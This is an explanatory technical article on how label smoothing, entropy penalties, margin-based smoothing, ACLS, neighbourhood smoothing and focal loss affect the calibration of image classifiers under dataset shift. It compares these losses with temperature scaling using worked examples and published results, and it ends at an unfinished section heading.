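# Focal loss, label smoothing and other calibration losses under dataset shift

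## Confidence, calibration error and dataset shift

A neural network image classifier assigns a probability to each class, and its users tend to read the highest one as the chance that the answer is right. A clinic, for example, might send every X-ray that scores below 80% to a radiologist and accept the classifier's answer for the rest. This rule is reliable only if the classifier is calibrated, which many are not. A calibrated classifier's confidence matches its accuracy, so predictions made at 80% are right about 80% of the time.

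Calibration losses are changes to the training objective that aim to make a model calibrated. The best known are label smoothing, entropy penalties, focal loss and the maximum mean calibration error penalty. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* that researchers long tested calibration methods mostly on data from the same distribution as the data used to fit them. In use, however, a classifier can receive images from other cameras or hospitals, or images taken in bad weather. Such a change between the training data and the data in use is called dataset shift.

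### From logits to confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a network with three classes outputs logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, and dividing each by this sum gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The network predicts cat, and its confidence, meaning the probability it gives to the class it predicts, is 66.5%. Adding the same number to all three logits doesn't change the probabilities, but doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 raises the confidence to 86.7% while the prediction stays the same.

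### Measuring calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true class and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. No finite test set can verify this exactly, because hardly any two predictions share the same confidence to the last digit. The expected calibration error (ECE) gets round the problem by sorting $n$ predictions into $M$ bins of similar confidence and averaging the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, with each bin $B_m$ weighted by its size:

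$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Ten invented predictions in two bins show the arithmetic.

| Bin | Predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50% | 34% wrong, 38% right, 42% wrong, 46% right | 40% | 50% | 10 points |
| 50–100% | 80% right, 85% wrong, 90% right, 92% wrong, 95% right, 98% right | 90% | 66.7% | 23.3 points |

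The lower bin holds four of the ten predictions and the upper bin six, so the ECE is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 23.3 = 18%. The classifier is underconfident in the lower bin and overconfident in the upper one, but the ECE doesn't show the direction of these errors because it uses absolute values. If the same predictions were placed in a single bin, the two errors would partly cancel. Mean confidence would be 70% and accuracy 60%, so the ECE would drop to 10%.

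Most predictions of a trained network fall into the top confidence bins, which then dominate the expected calibration error (ECE), so some researchers choose bin edges that put equally many predictions into each bin. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) showed that the ECE estimate is also biased, by an amount that depends on the model's accuracy. In one of its comparisons, more accurate models had higher or lower ECE depending on the number of bins. Small differences in ECE therefore deserve little weight, especially between papers that bin differently.

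The Brier score does not use bins. It is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the true label, written as 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, averaged over inputs. If the animal in the example above is a cat, the score is (0.665 − 1)² + 0.245² + 0.090² = 0.18. If it is a dog, the score is 1.02. Some authors divide by the number of classes, which makes the values much smaller.

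A classifier that ignores the image and always returns the overall class frequencies has an ECE of zero in the long run, even though it is useless. The Brier score penalises this classifier because the score is a proper loss, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. However, the Brier score mixes calibration with accuracy, so it gets worse on harder images even where the classifier remains well calibrated.

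A third measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), depends only on the order of the scores. It is the chance that a score ranks a random member of one group above a random member of another, and random guessing gives 50%. The table has six correct predictions and four errors, which make 24 pairs of one correct prediction and one error. The correct prediction has the higher confidence in 16 of them, so the AUROC for separating correct predictions from errors is 67%. Halving all ten confidences would raise the ECE to 25% but leave the AUROC unchanged.

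### Why cross-entropy makes networks overconfident

Cross-entropy, the standard training loss for classifiers, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class. For the cat with logits 2, 1 and 0, it is 0.41. Doubling the logits cuts it to 0.14, and multiplying them by ten cuts it to about 0.00005. The prediction was already correct, but the loss keeps falling as the logits grow and reaches zero only in the limit. If the animal were a dog, doubling the logits would raise the loss from 1.41 to 2.14. Scaling up the logits therefore lowers the training loss when nearly all training examples are already classified correctly, as is normal for a large network late in training. On new images, where more predictions are wrong, the same large logits produce confident errors.

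Cross-entropy is a proper loss, but a proper loss guarantees calibration only at its minimum with unlimited data, as Minderer and colleagues note. It offers no such guarantee on a finite training set that the network can fit completely.

*Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues, 2020) tracked calibration while training a 50-layer residual network (ResNet-50) on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. After the learning rate dropped at epoch 150, the average test loss and the expected calibration error (ECE) both began to rise. Loss kept falling on correctly classified test images, so the rise came entirely from misclassified ones, where the network was becoming more confident in its wrong answers. Guo and colleagues had seen a related pattern on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, where test error improved from 29% to 27% while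 test cross-entropy got worse. Selecting a network on accuracy alone therefore favours training through the period when cross-entropy worsens.

These results come from older networks, and not all networks are overconfident. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested three newer pretrained image models, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, on ImageNet, the standard thousand-class image collection. All three were underconfident. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time and had an ECE of 9.4%, compared with 3.8% for an older, less accurate Vision Transformer. Hekler and colleagues suspect that architecture, pretraining data or heavy regularisation causes the underconfidence, but they did not separate the effects of these factors.

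### Temperature scaling

If overconfidence comes mostly from the size of the logits, the easiest remedy is to rescale them. Temperature scaling divides all logits by one number $T$ before the softmax. A $T$ above 1 lowers confidence and a $T$ below 1 raises it. The largest logit stays the largest, so predictions and accuracy do not change. With $T = 2$, the logits 4, 2 and 0 become 2, 1 and 0, and confidence in the cat falls from 86.7% back to 66.5%. After training, practitioners choose the $T$ that gives the lowest cross-entropy on held-out data. Corrections made after training are called post-hoc calibration, and temperature scaling is the simplest form.

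Guo and colleagues found temperature scaling hard to beat. It cut the ECE of a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-100 from 16.53% to 1.26%, and that of a 152-layer network on ImageNet from 5.48% to 1.86%. A more flexible variant with a separate factor for each class had nearly identical factors after fitting, which suggests that most of the miscalibration came from the overall scale of the logits. A calibration loss has to outperform temperature scaling or improve on it when the two are combined, and how well they combine depends on the strength of the penalty. However, Guo and colleagues assumed that the held-out data and the test data come from the same distribution.

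### Source data, shifted data and unfamiliar inputs

Source data come from the same distribution as the training set, and are usually a held-out part of the same collection.

Shifted data contain the same classes but come from a different distribution. Every image still has a correct label, so accuracy, ECE and Brier score still apply. Some shifts are artificial. CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C contain standard test images altered by noise, blur, fog, compression and other corruptions at five levels of severity. Other shifts occur naturally. The eight tasks of Roschewitz and colleagues include mammograms from a different scanner, tissue slides with different staining and wildlife photographs from other places. Class frequencies also change in several of these tasks, whereas corrupting a fixed set of test images leaves them the same.

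The assumption that a shift preserves labels can become doubtful when the shift is severe. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski et al., 2026) adds simulated cloud to satellite images and describes the shift as label-preserving only while the label remains recoverable. Mean accuracy fell to 15% at the highest severity, where some images may no longer show what their label names.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs belong to none of the classes the network was trained on. For example, a CIFAR-10 network shown a photograph of a house number must choose among airplanes, frogs, trucks and seven other classes, all of which are wrong. Because no class is correct, there is no accuracy for confidence to match, so class calibration is undefined. We can still measure whether confidence is lower on such inputs than on familiar ones. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*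 (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) lists AUROC among the usual measures for this, with confidence as the baseline score.

Usage in the literature is looser. Mukhoti and colleagues, for instance, count the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C as OOD.

### Calibration at rising corruption severity

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the standard experiment on calibration under shift in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They trained a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet, then tested each on the clean test set and on 80 corrupted versions of it, covering 16 types of corruption at five intensities. For each intensity, they reported how accuracy, ECE and Brier score varied across the 16 types. They also tested models on digits, newsgroup posts and advertising data from Criteo. In the Criteo data, they simulated shift by replacing a growing share of the categorical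 features with random values.

On CIFAR-10 they compared seven methods:

- the plain network
- the plain network with temperature scaling
- dropout at test time, which averages predictions over random deletions of units
- an ensemble of ten separately trained networks
- stochastic variational inference, which learns a distribution over the weights
- dropout confined to the last layer
- variational inference confined to the last layer

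The benchmark covers seven methods, but none is a calibration loss such as label smoothing, an entropy penalty, focal loss or the maximum mean calibration error penalty, so the benchmark gives no direct evidence about these losses.

The table gives the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of the ECE for four of the methods over all shifted versions of each test set.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Criteo |
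|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 5.7 / 12.7 / 28.8% | 5.7 / 10.2 / 16.4% | 4.1 / 9.7 / 13.5% |
| Temperature scaling | 2.2 / 4.9 / 18.0% | 3.1 / 7.2 / 12.9% | 5.5 / 11.3 / 14.9% |
| Dropout | 2.1 / 3.4 / 17.4% | 1.7 / 4.3 / 10.9% | 4.3 / 8.5 / 11.6% |
| Ensemble | 3.1 / 3.7 / 11.0% | 2.2 / 3.2 / 5.3% | 4.4 / 10.0 / 14.1% |

Ovadia and colleagues concluded that good calibration on source data does not guarantee good calibration under shift, and that temperature scaling falls well behind the better methods as shift grows. On the image data, the temperature-scaled network still has a lower ECE than the plain one at every quartile, so the common summary "temperature scaling fails under shift" is too strong there. Its error can still be large, with an ECE on CIFAR-10 of 2.2% at the lower quartile and 18.0% at the upper. On the Criteo data, temperature scaling made calibration worse.

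Temperature scaling chooses $T$ to close the average gap between confidence and accuracy on source data, then keeps it fixed. Suppose both are 90% after scaling, and heavy blur lowers accuracy to 60% but confidence only to 80%. The network is then overconfident by 20 points, and $T$ does not change to correct this.

Minderer and colleagues later found that calibration decays more slowly under corruption in Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers, two designs without convolutions, than in older families. In the newer models that Hekler and colleagues tested, ECE even fell as corruption grew. These models started out underconfident, and shift raises confidence relative to accuracy, so the two errors offset each other. Temperature scaling on clean images removes the initial underconfidence, and for EVA at the highest severity it left ECE 3.4 points higher than without scaling. The fall in ECE under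 shift seems to depend on pretraining with similar images, since ECE again rose with classification error when ConvNeXt and BEiT were fine-tuned on photographs of skin lesions.

The problem persists elsewhere. In the satellite study, models pretrained on satellite or aerial images had a mean ECE of 2.3% on two clean colour-image datasets and 44% under heavy cloud, while models pretrained on ordinary photographs went from 2.4% to 25%. Lehmann and colleagues found that temperature scaling could not counteract the damage. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained two networks on chest X-rays from one source and tested them on X-rays from another. The temperatures, fitted on the whole validation set of 202 source images, were all below 1, which raises every confidence in a yes-or-no task. Scaling hardly changed the ECE on the new X-rays, but it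 raised the average confidence of wrong predictions in all four cases, in one of them from 72.1% to 76.4%. Fitting the temperature on source images therefore made the networks more confident on data where they were less accurate.

A calibration loss acts earlier than temperature scaling, while the network is still learning its features and logits. It might therefore produce a network whose confidence falls when its accuracy does, which a single fixed temperature cannot do. Or it might only lower confidence everywhere, and look good on corrupted images because its confidence was already low before the corruption, as with the underconfident models of Hekler and colleagues. The questions are which of the two happens, whether any gain remains once the cross-entropy network gets its own temperature, and how much worse the lower confidence makes the network at ranking errors, spotting unfamiliar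 inputs and training other networks.

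## How label smoothing and entropy penalties lower confidence

Cross-entropy keeps falling as the logits grow, even on images the network already classifies correctly. Label smoothing raises the loss for near-certain predictions by changing the training label, and the entropy penalty does so by adding a term to the loss.

### The smoothed label

A standard training label is one-hot, with a 1 for the true class and a 0 for every other class. Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, mixed it with the uniform distribution, which gives every class the same probability:

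$$q_k = (1-\varepsilon)\,y_k + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

Here $y_k$ is the one-hot label, $K$ the number of classes and $\varepsilon$ the smoothing amount, typically between 0.01 and 0.1. With ten classes and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the true class gets 0.9 + 0.01 = 0.91 and each of the other nine gets 0.01. The rule comes from label noise. Replacing the true label 10% of the time with a class drawn at random from all ten would give these same values on average.

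The loss is still a cross-entropy, but against the smoothed label, and it splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_k q_k \ln p_k = (1-\varepsilon)\,(-\ln p_y) + \varepsilon\Bigl(-\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \ln p_k\Bigr)$$

The first part is ordinary cross-entropy on the true class $y$, weighted by $1-\varepsilon$. The second is the cross-entropy against the uniform distribution $u$, which equals $\text{KL}(u\,\|\,p)$ plus the constant $\ln K$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\text{KL}(a\,\|\,b) = \sum_k a_k \ln(a_k/b_k)$, measures how much $b$ differs from $a$ and is zero only when the two are equal. Dropping the constant and dividing by $1-\varepsilon$ gives

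$$-\ln p_y + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\,\text{KL}(u\,\|\,p)$$

Label smoothing is therefore cross-entropy plus a pull towards the uniform distribution. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the pull has a weight of 1/9.

### Why the best logit gap is finite

The derivative of the loss with respect to the logit of class $k$ is $p_k - q_k$. With a one-hot label, this is $p_y - 1$ for the true class, which stays negative however confident the network is, so training keeps raising that logit. With the smoothed label it is $p_y - 0.91$, which changes sign at a confidence of 91%. The loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the smoothed label, and the gap between the true logit and each of the others is then

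$$\ln\frac{0.91}{0.01} = \ln 91 \approx 4.5$$

The table compares the two losses for a ten-class network whose nine wrong logits are all equal.

| Logit gap | Confidence | Cross-entropy | Smoothed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45.1% | 0.797 | 0.977 |
| 4.5 | 91.0% | 0.094 | 0.500 |
| 7 | 99.2% | 0.008 | 0.638 |
| 10 | 99.96% | 0.0004 | 0.900 |

The smoothed loss equals the cross-entropy plus 0.09 times the gap, because each of the nine wrong classes adds 0.01 times its gap. Widening the gap from 7 to 10 lowers the cross-entropy by less than 0.01 but raises the added term by 0.27.

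For $K$ classes and smoothing $\varepsilon$, the logit gap that minimizes the loss is $\ln(1 + K(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)$. This is 7.6 for 100 classes at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and 9.1 for 1,000 classes at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The gap grows with $K$ because the probability left over from the correct class is split among more wrong classes, but the optimal confidence stays close to $1-\varepsilon$.

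This calculation does not depend on the network's accuracy. Label smoothing is not a proper loss, as Horowitz and Gal (2026) point out in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*. Suppose a blurred photograph has a 60% chance of showing a cat and a 40% chance of showing a dog. With ten classes and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the smoothed loss is lowest when the network predicts 55% for cat and 37% for dog. A network with unlimited training data would therefore end up underconfident. A network that overfits a finite training set is overconfident, and label smoothing improves its calibration to the extent that the two errors cancel.

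### The entropy penalty

Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, kept the one-hot labels and subtracted the entropy of the prediction from the loss:

$$L = -\ln p_y - \beta H(p), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, when all classes are equally likely. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily the loss penalizes confident predictions. Pereyra and colleagues wanted lower test error and did not measure calibration error. On CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, adding the penalty to a network with dropout cut the error from 7.04% to 6.77%, compared with 6.89% for label smoothing.

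This penalty also gives a finite best gap. If all wrong logits are equal, the derivative of the loss is zero where the confidence times the gap equals $1/\beta$. Pereyra and colleagues found that $\beta = 0.1$ worked best on CIFAR-10. With ten classes, the best gap is then about 10 and the best confidence is 99.96%. Label smoothing with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ lowers confidence much more, to 91%, and the entropy penalty would need a $\beta$ of about 0.24 to match it.

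Pereyra and colleagues also tried penalizing predictions only when their entropy falls below a threshold $\Gamma$, by adding $\beta\max(0, \Gamma - H(p))$ to the loss. This penalty has no effect early in training, when predictions are still uncertain. Initial experiments suggested faster convergence, but the threshold also had to be tuned, and in most cases the version without a threshold did about as well.

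### Opposite directions from the uniform distribution

The divergence $\text{KL}(p\,\|\,u)$ equals $\ln K - H(p)$, so subtracting the entropy from the loss is the same as adding $\text{KL}(p\,\|\,u)$, apart from a constant. Label smoothing adds $\text{KL}(u\,\|\,p)$. Pereyra and colleagues noted that the two penalties differ only in the direction of the divergence. *Generalized Entropy Regularization* (Meister, Salesky and Cotterell, 2020) later showed that both are limiting cases of one family of divergences.

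The direction matters because the KL divergence is not symmetric. For the ten-class network with equal wrong logits, the values are:

| Logit gap | Label smoothing, KL(u‖p) | Entropy penalty, KL(p‖u) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.85 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 6.70 | 2.30 |
| 20 | 15.70 | 2.30 |

The label smoothing term grows without limit as the probabilities of the wrong classes approach zero. With ten classes, the entropy term can't exceed $\ln 10 = 2.30$, so its gradient almost vanishes once a prediction is nearly certain.

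The two penalties also act differently on the wrong classes. Pereyra and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a BMW, for which a good network might assign a probability of $10^{-3}$ to "Audi" and $10^{-9}$ to "carrot". Label smoothing adds the same upward pull, $\varepsilon/K$, to both logits. The entropy penalty pulls on each logit with strength $\beta p_k(-\ln p_k - H(p))$, which is over 300,000 times larger for "Audi" than for "carrot". The entropy penalty therefore does much less than label smoothing to narrow the gap between the logits of plausible and absurd mistakes.

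Both divergences are zero at the uniform distribution and push confidence down, so a loss can include both. Roschewitz and colleagues combined them because of what they call the penalties' symmetric effects, using $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.1$ on every task. For a ten-class training image, the confidence that minimizes the loss is 95.5% with label smoothing alone, 99.96% with the entropy penalty alone, and 92.1% with both. The entropy penalty has more effect in the combination because label smoothing keeps predictions away from certainty, where the entropy gradient would vanish. This may help explain why the combination usually had the best-calibrated raw probabilities in their tests on shifted data, but they did not test the explanation.

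### Calibration on source data

*When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) tests whether label smoothing improves calibration and compares it with temperature scaling, using only source data. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) with 15 bins.

| Task and network | Cross-entropy | With temperature scaling | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 15.0% | 2.1% | 2.4% (ε = 0.05) |
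| ImageNet, Inception-v4 | 7.1% | 2.2% | 3.5% (ε = 0.1) |
| English–German translation, Transformer | 5.6% | 1.8% | 1.9% (ε = 0.1) |

Label smoothing at least halved calibration error on each task. Temperature scaling reduced it slightly more on every task and needed no retraining, though Müller and colleagues had not tuned label smoothing's $\varepsilon$ extensively on ImageNet. In translation, the network trained with label smoothing produced better translations than the one trained without it, but had worse cross-entropy on held-out text at every temperature they applied.

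Later results are less uniform. Horowitz and Gal chose the smoothing amount by cross-entropy on validation data and measured ECE with bins that each held the same number of predictions. For a ResNet-50, label smoothing cut the ECE from 5.9% to 1.4% on CIFAR-100 but raised it from 2.5% to 3.9% on CIFAR-10. A fixed pull towards lower confidence helps most when the network is badly overconfident without it.

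### Tight, evenly spaced clusters

Label smoothing also changes the features from which the network computes its logits. Apart from a bias term, the last layer computes the logit of class $k$ as the product $x^\top w_k$ of the image's feature vector $x$ and a weight vector $w_k$. Müller and colleagues relate this product to a distance:

$$\|x - w_k\|^2 = x^\top x - 2x^\top w_k + w_k^\top w_k$$

The term $x^\top x$ is the same for every class, and $w_k^\top w_k$ usually varies little between classes. A high logit therefore means the features lie close to $w_k$, which acts as a template for the class. The smoothed loss is lowest when all wrong logits are equal, so training with it moves the features toward the template of the true class and to equal distances from all the others.

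Müller and colleagues tested this by picking three classes, finding the plane through their templates and projecting the features of individual images onto it. Without smoothing, the images of each class formed a broad cluster. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the clusters were much tighter and sat at the corners of a regular triangle. The pattern appeared on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, each with a different architecture, and accuracy barely changed. The evidence is visual and covers only a few chosen classes, but it agrees with the effect expected from the loss.

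The tight clusters lose information about how much each image resembles other classes. Müller and colleagues compared ImageNet images of toy poodles, miniature poodles and tench, a fish. In the network trained without smoothing, poodle images varied continuously in their distance from the tench cluster. Smoothing almost erased this variation, which they give as the reason their smoothed networks were poor teachers for smaller networks.

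On validation images, the clusters spread towards the centre of the triangle, so confidence varied and could match accuracy. If every image had landed at the centre of its cluster, every prediction would have had the same confidence.

### Penalising only large gaps

Label smoothing penalises every logit gap, even on images where the network is already unsure. Liu, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2022), in *The Devil is in the Margin*, argue that this constant push towards equal logits, which would carry no information about the class, stands in the way of the best balance between accuracy and calibration. Their margin-based label smoothing allows gaps up to a margin $m$ and penalises only the excess:

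$$L = -\ln p_y + \lambda\sum_k \max\bigl(0,\; \max_j z_j - z_k - m\bigr)$$

Suppose the logits are 12, 5 and 0 and the margin is 10. The gaps to the largest logit are 0, 7 and 12. Only the gap of 12 exceeds the margin, by 2, so with $\lambda = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.2. If the largest logit fell to 10, the penalty would be zero and only cross-entropy would remain. When the margin is zero and the prediction is correct, the penalty has the same linear form as label smoothing.

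Liu and colleagues fixed $\lambda$ at 0.1 and used validation data to choose the margin, settling on 6 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class set of small images. A ten-class network with every gap at 6 has a confidence of 97.8%. The method thus prevents extreme confidence on training images but allows confidence well above the 91% that label smoothing targets at $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

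### Adaptive and conditional smoothing

The margin penalty has the same slope whether a gap exceeds the margin by a little or a lot. Park, Noh and colleagues (2023), in *ACLS*, made the pressure grow with the excess. The name stands for adaptive and conditional label smoothing: adaptive because the amount of smoothing depends on the logits, and conditional because it applies only beyond a margin $M$. The method works in three steps:

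1. It finds the class with the largest logit, $\hat{y}$, and measures how far this logit lies above each of the others.
2. If the largest logit exceeds the smallest by more than $M$, training pushes the largest one down with a force of $\lambda_1(z_{\hat{y}} - \min_k z_k - M)$.
3. For every other class $j$ whose gap exceeds $M$, training pushes its logit up with a force of $\lambda_2(z_{\hat{y}} - z_j - M)$.

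These forces correspond to a penalty on the squared excess, which Park and colleagues add to cross-entropy with $\lambda_1 = 0.1$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.01$. For the logits 12, 5 and 0 with a margin of 10, ACLS pushes the first logit down with a force of 0.2 and the third up with a force of 0.02. If the first logit were 14, both forces would double. The margin-based penalty applies a force of 0.1 in both cases.

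Park and colleagues also criticise margin-based smoothing for never directly lowering the target of the predicted class, where overconfidence arises. This is true only if the largest logit is treated as a constant when taking the gradient. Training with the full gradient of Liu and colleagues' formula also lowers the largest logit. A clearer difference is that ACLS pushes logits harder the more they exceed the margin.

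Park and colleagues report the following ECE values on source data for ResNet-50 networks.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 5.85% | 3.73% | 9.10% |
| Cross-entropy with temperature scaling | 3.68% | 1.63% | 1.86% |
| Entropy penalty | 3.01% | 4.00% | 8.63% |
| Label smoothing | 2.79% | 3.17% | 2.33% |
| Margin-based smoothing | 1.16% | 1.64% | 4.07% |
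| ACLS | 1.12% | 1.05% | 1.02% |

ACLS has the lowest calibration error in every column, but the size of its lead on CIFAR-10 depends on the binning. With bins that hold equal numbers of samples, its error there is 2.87%, compared with 2.99% for the entropy penalty and 3.18% for margin-based smoothing. Its lead on the other two datasets holds under either binning. Margin-based smoothing matches temperature scaling on Tiny-ImageNet and does worse than plain label smoothing on ImageNet.

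ACLS can also change which class the model predicts during training. If two classes are nearly tied and a third is far below, lowering the top class's score can put the second class ahead. Park and colleagues saw this in 0.29% of samples during the last epoch on Tiny-ImageNet.

The main experiments on ACLS use only source data, and Liu and colleagues list behaviour under shift as an open question for margin-based smoothing. Horowitz and Gal later tested the margin-based loss on corrupted images in five combinations of dataset and network. Its ECE was lower than that of cross-entropy in all five but higher than that of plain label smoothing in four, so the margin's advantage on source data did not carry over to most of the corrupted sets.

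### Smoothing between neighbours

Neighborhood Smoothing (NeSCal), which Horowitz and Gal published in October 2026, pulls predictions towards each other instead of towards the uniform distribution. The network first trains with cross-entropy alone, so that its features become meaningful. The method then links each training image to the ten images with the most similar features and keeps these links for the rest of training. From then on the loss includes a penalty on disagreement between linked images, whose weight shrinks as training continues:

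$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\,\text{JS}(p_i\,\|\,p_j)$$

Here $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy, and $W_{ij}$ is 1 for linked images and 0 otherwise. In practice the method averages the penalty over the links. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, JS, is the average KL divergence of the two predictions from their midpoint. It ranges from 0 to 1 with base-2 logarithms. In a two-class task, the divergence is 0.21 between neighbours with probabilities of (0.99, 0.01) and (0.6, 0.4), and zero if both neighbours are at (0.99, 0.01), even if both predictions are wrong.

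Suppose the network's predictions for two neighbours each have an 80% chance of being right, but its confidence is 95% for one and 75% for the other. Averaging the two confidences gives 85%, which cuts the first error from 15 points to 5 and leaves the second at 5. If both confidences were 95%, averaging would change nothing. Horowitz and Gal prove that averaging helps only when the mean squared difference between neighbours' calibration errors is larger than the mean squared difference between their true chances of being right. Averaging can't remove overconfidence that neighbours share, so a global correction such as temperature scaling is still useful.

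Their source-data results fit this account. Before temperature scaling, NeSCal often had a higher ECE than the other losses. After each network received its own temperature, NeSCal had the lowest test cross-entropy in seven of eight image and tabular settings. Linking images at random instead of by similarity removed NeSCal's gain over training with plain cross-entropy in all three settings where the researchers tried it.

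Horowitz and Gal tested NeSCal on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. It had a lower ECE than cross-entropy in four of five settings, with the largest drop, from 25.5% to 19.0%, for a wide residual network on CIFAR-100. Plain label smoothing had a lower ECE than NeSCal in all five settings, including 17.8% for the wide residual network, but NeSCal classified corrupted images more accurately in four of the five. The comparison did not include a temperature-scaled cross-entropy network or natural shifts.

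## How focal loss lowers confidence

Label smoothing and the entropy penalty pull every prediction towards the uniform distribution. Focal loss has no such pull. It multiplies the cross-entropy of each training example by a weight that shrinks as the network becomes surer of the true class:

$$L = -(1-p)^\gamma \ln p$$

Here $p$ is the probability the network gives to the true class, and the focal exponent $\gamma$ sets the penalty strength. At $\gamma = 0$ the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. At $\gamma = 2$ the loss is 1% of cross-entropy for an example with $p = 0.9$ and 81% for one with $p = 0.1$.

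Lin, Goyal and colleagues introduced focal loss in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (2017) to make object detectors more accurate, not better calibrated. The detectors they targeted check about 100,000 locations in each image, and background can outnumber objects by 1,000 to 1. Suppose a detector assigns the true class a probability of 99% at each of 100,000 background locations but only 10% at each of 100 object locations. Under cross-entropy, the background adds 1,005 to the total loss and the objects add 230, so training mostly refines predictions that are already correct. Under focal loss with $\gamma = 2$, which worked best for Lin and colleagues, the background adds 0.1 and the objects add 187.

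### A smaller gradient for confident predictions

The effect on confidence comes from the gradient. Differentiating the loss with respect to $p$ gives

$$\frac{dL}{dp} = -\frac{(1-p)^\gamma}{p} + \gamma(1-p)^{\gamma-1}\ln p = -\frac{1}{p}\,g(p,\gamma)$$

$$g(p,\gamma) = (1-p)^\gamma - \gamma p(1-p)^{\gamma-1}\ln p$$

The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to $p$ is $-1/p$, and the derivative of focal loss is $g$ times that. Both losses depend on the network's weights only through $p$, so by the chain rule, focal loss also multiplies the example's gradient for every weight by $g$.

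| Probability of true class | g at γ = 1 | g at γ = 3 | g at γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.13 | 1.29 | 1.35 |
| 0.2 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 0.99 |
| 0.25 | 1.10 | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.004 | 0.00006 |

At $\gamma = 3$, the gradient is 13% larger than under cross-entropy for an example at $p = 0.2$ and about 260 times smaller for one at $p = 0.9$.

The factor stays positive for every $p$ below 1, so the gradient never changes sign. With a one-hot label, focal loss is therefore lowest at complete certainty, whereas label smoothing is lowest at the finite logit gap of 4.5. Confidence stays lower under focal loss because its growth becomes extremely slow.

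### Entropy and the size of the weights

Mukhoti and colleagues linked focal loss to the entropy penalty through an inequality. For $\gamma \ge 1$, Bernoulli's inequality states that $(1-p)^\gamma \ge 1-\gamma p$. Multiplying both sides by $-\ln p$, which is never negative, gives

$$L \;\ge\; -\ln p + \gamma p\ln p \;\ge\; -\ln p - \gamma H$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the whole prediction. The second step holds because $-p\ln p$ is only the true class's share of $H$. The right-hand side is the loss of Pereyra and colleagues with $\beta = \gamma$, so focal loss is an upper bound on an entropy-penalised cross-entropy.

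The bound is loose. At $p = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 3$, the focal loss is 0.0001 and the middle expression is −0.18. All three expressions are also zero when a prediction is correct and completely certain, so the inequality alone doesn't prove that focal loss keeps entropy high.

Mukhoti and colleagues also made an argument about weights. A network can scale up its logits by enlarging its last-layer weights. Focal loss speeds up this growth while $p$ is low and slows it once $g$ falls below 1, at a $p$ of about 0.37 for $\gamma = 1$ and 0.25 for $\gamma = 3$. They trained four ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10, one with cross-entropy and the others with focal exponents of 1, 2 and 3. The last-layer weights were larger under focal loss at first, but the order reversed between epochs 150 and 250, as the cross-entropy network was becoming miscalibrated. The focal exponent of 3 gave the best calibration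 of the three.

Batch normalisation and weight decay complicate such comparisons in deep networks, so Mukhoti and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression with two weights and without either technique. They used 4,000 training points and flipped a tenth of the labels. Cross-entropy and focal loss with $\gamma = 1$ found the same decision regions, but cross-entropy produced much larger weights and was more than 90% confident in nearly all its errors. This confirms the effect on the weights but is weaker evidence about calibration, because with a tenth of the labels flipped, even a perfectly calibrated model would be about 90% confident in many of its errors.

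### Choosing the exponent by example

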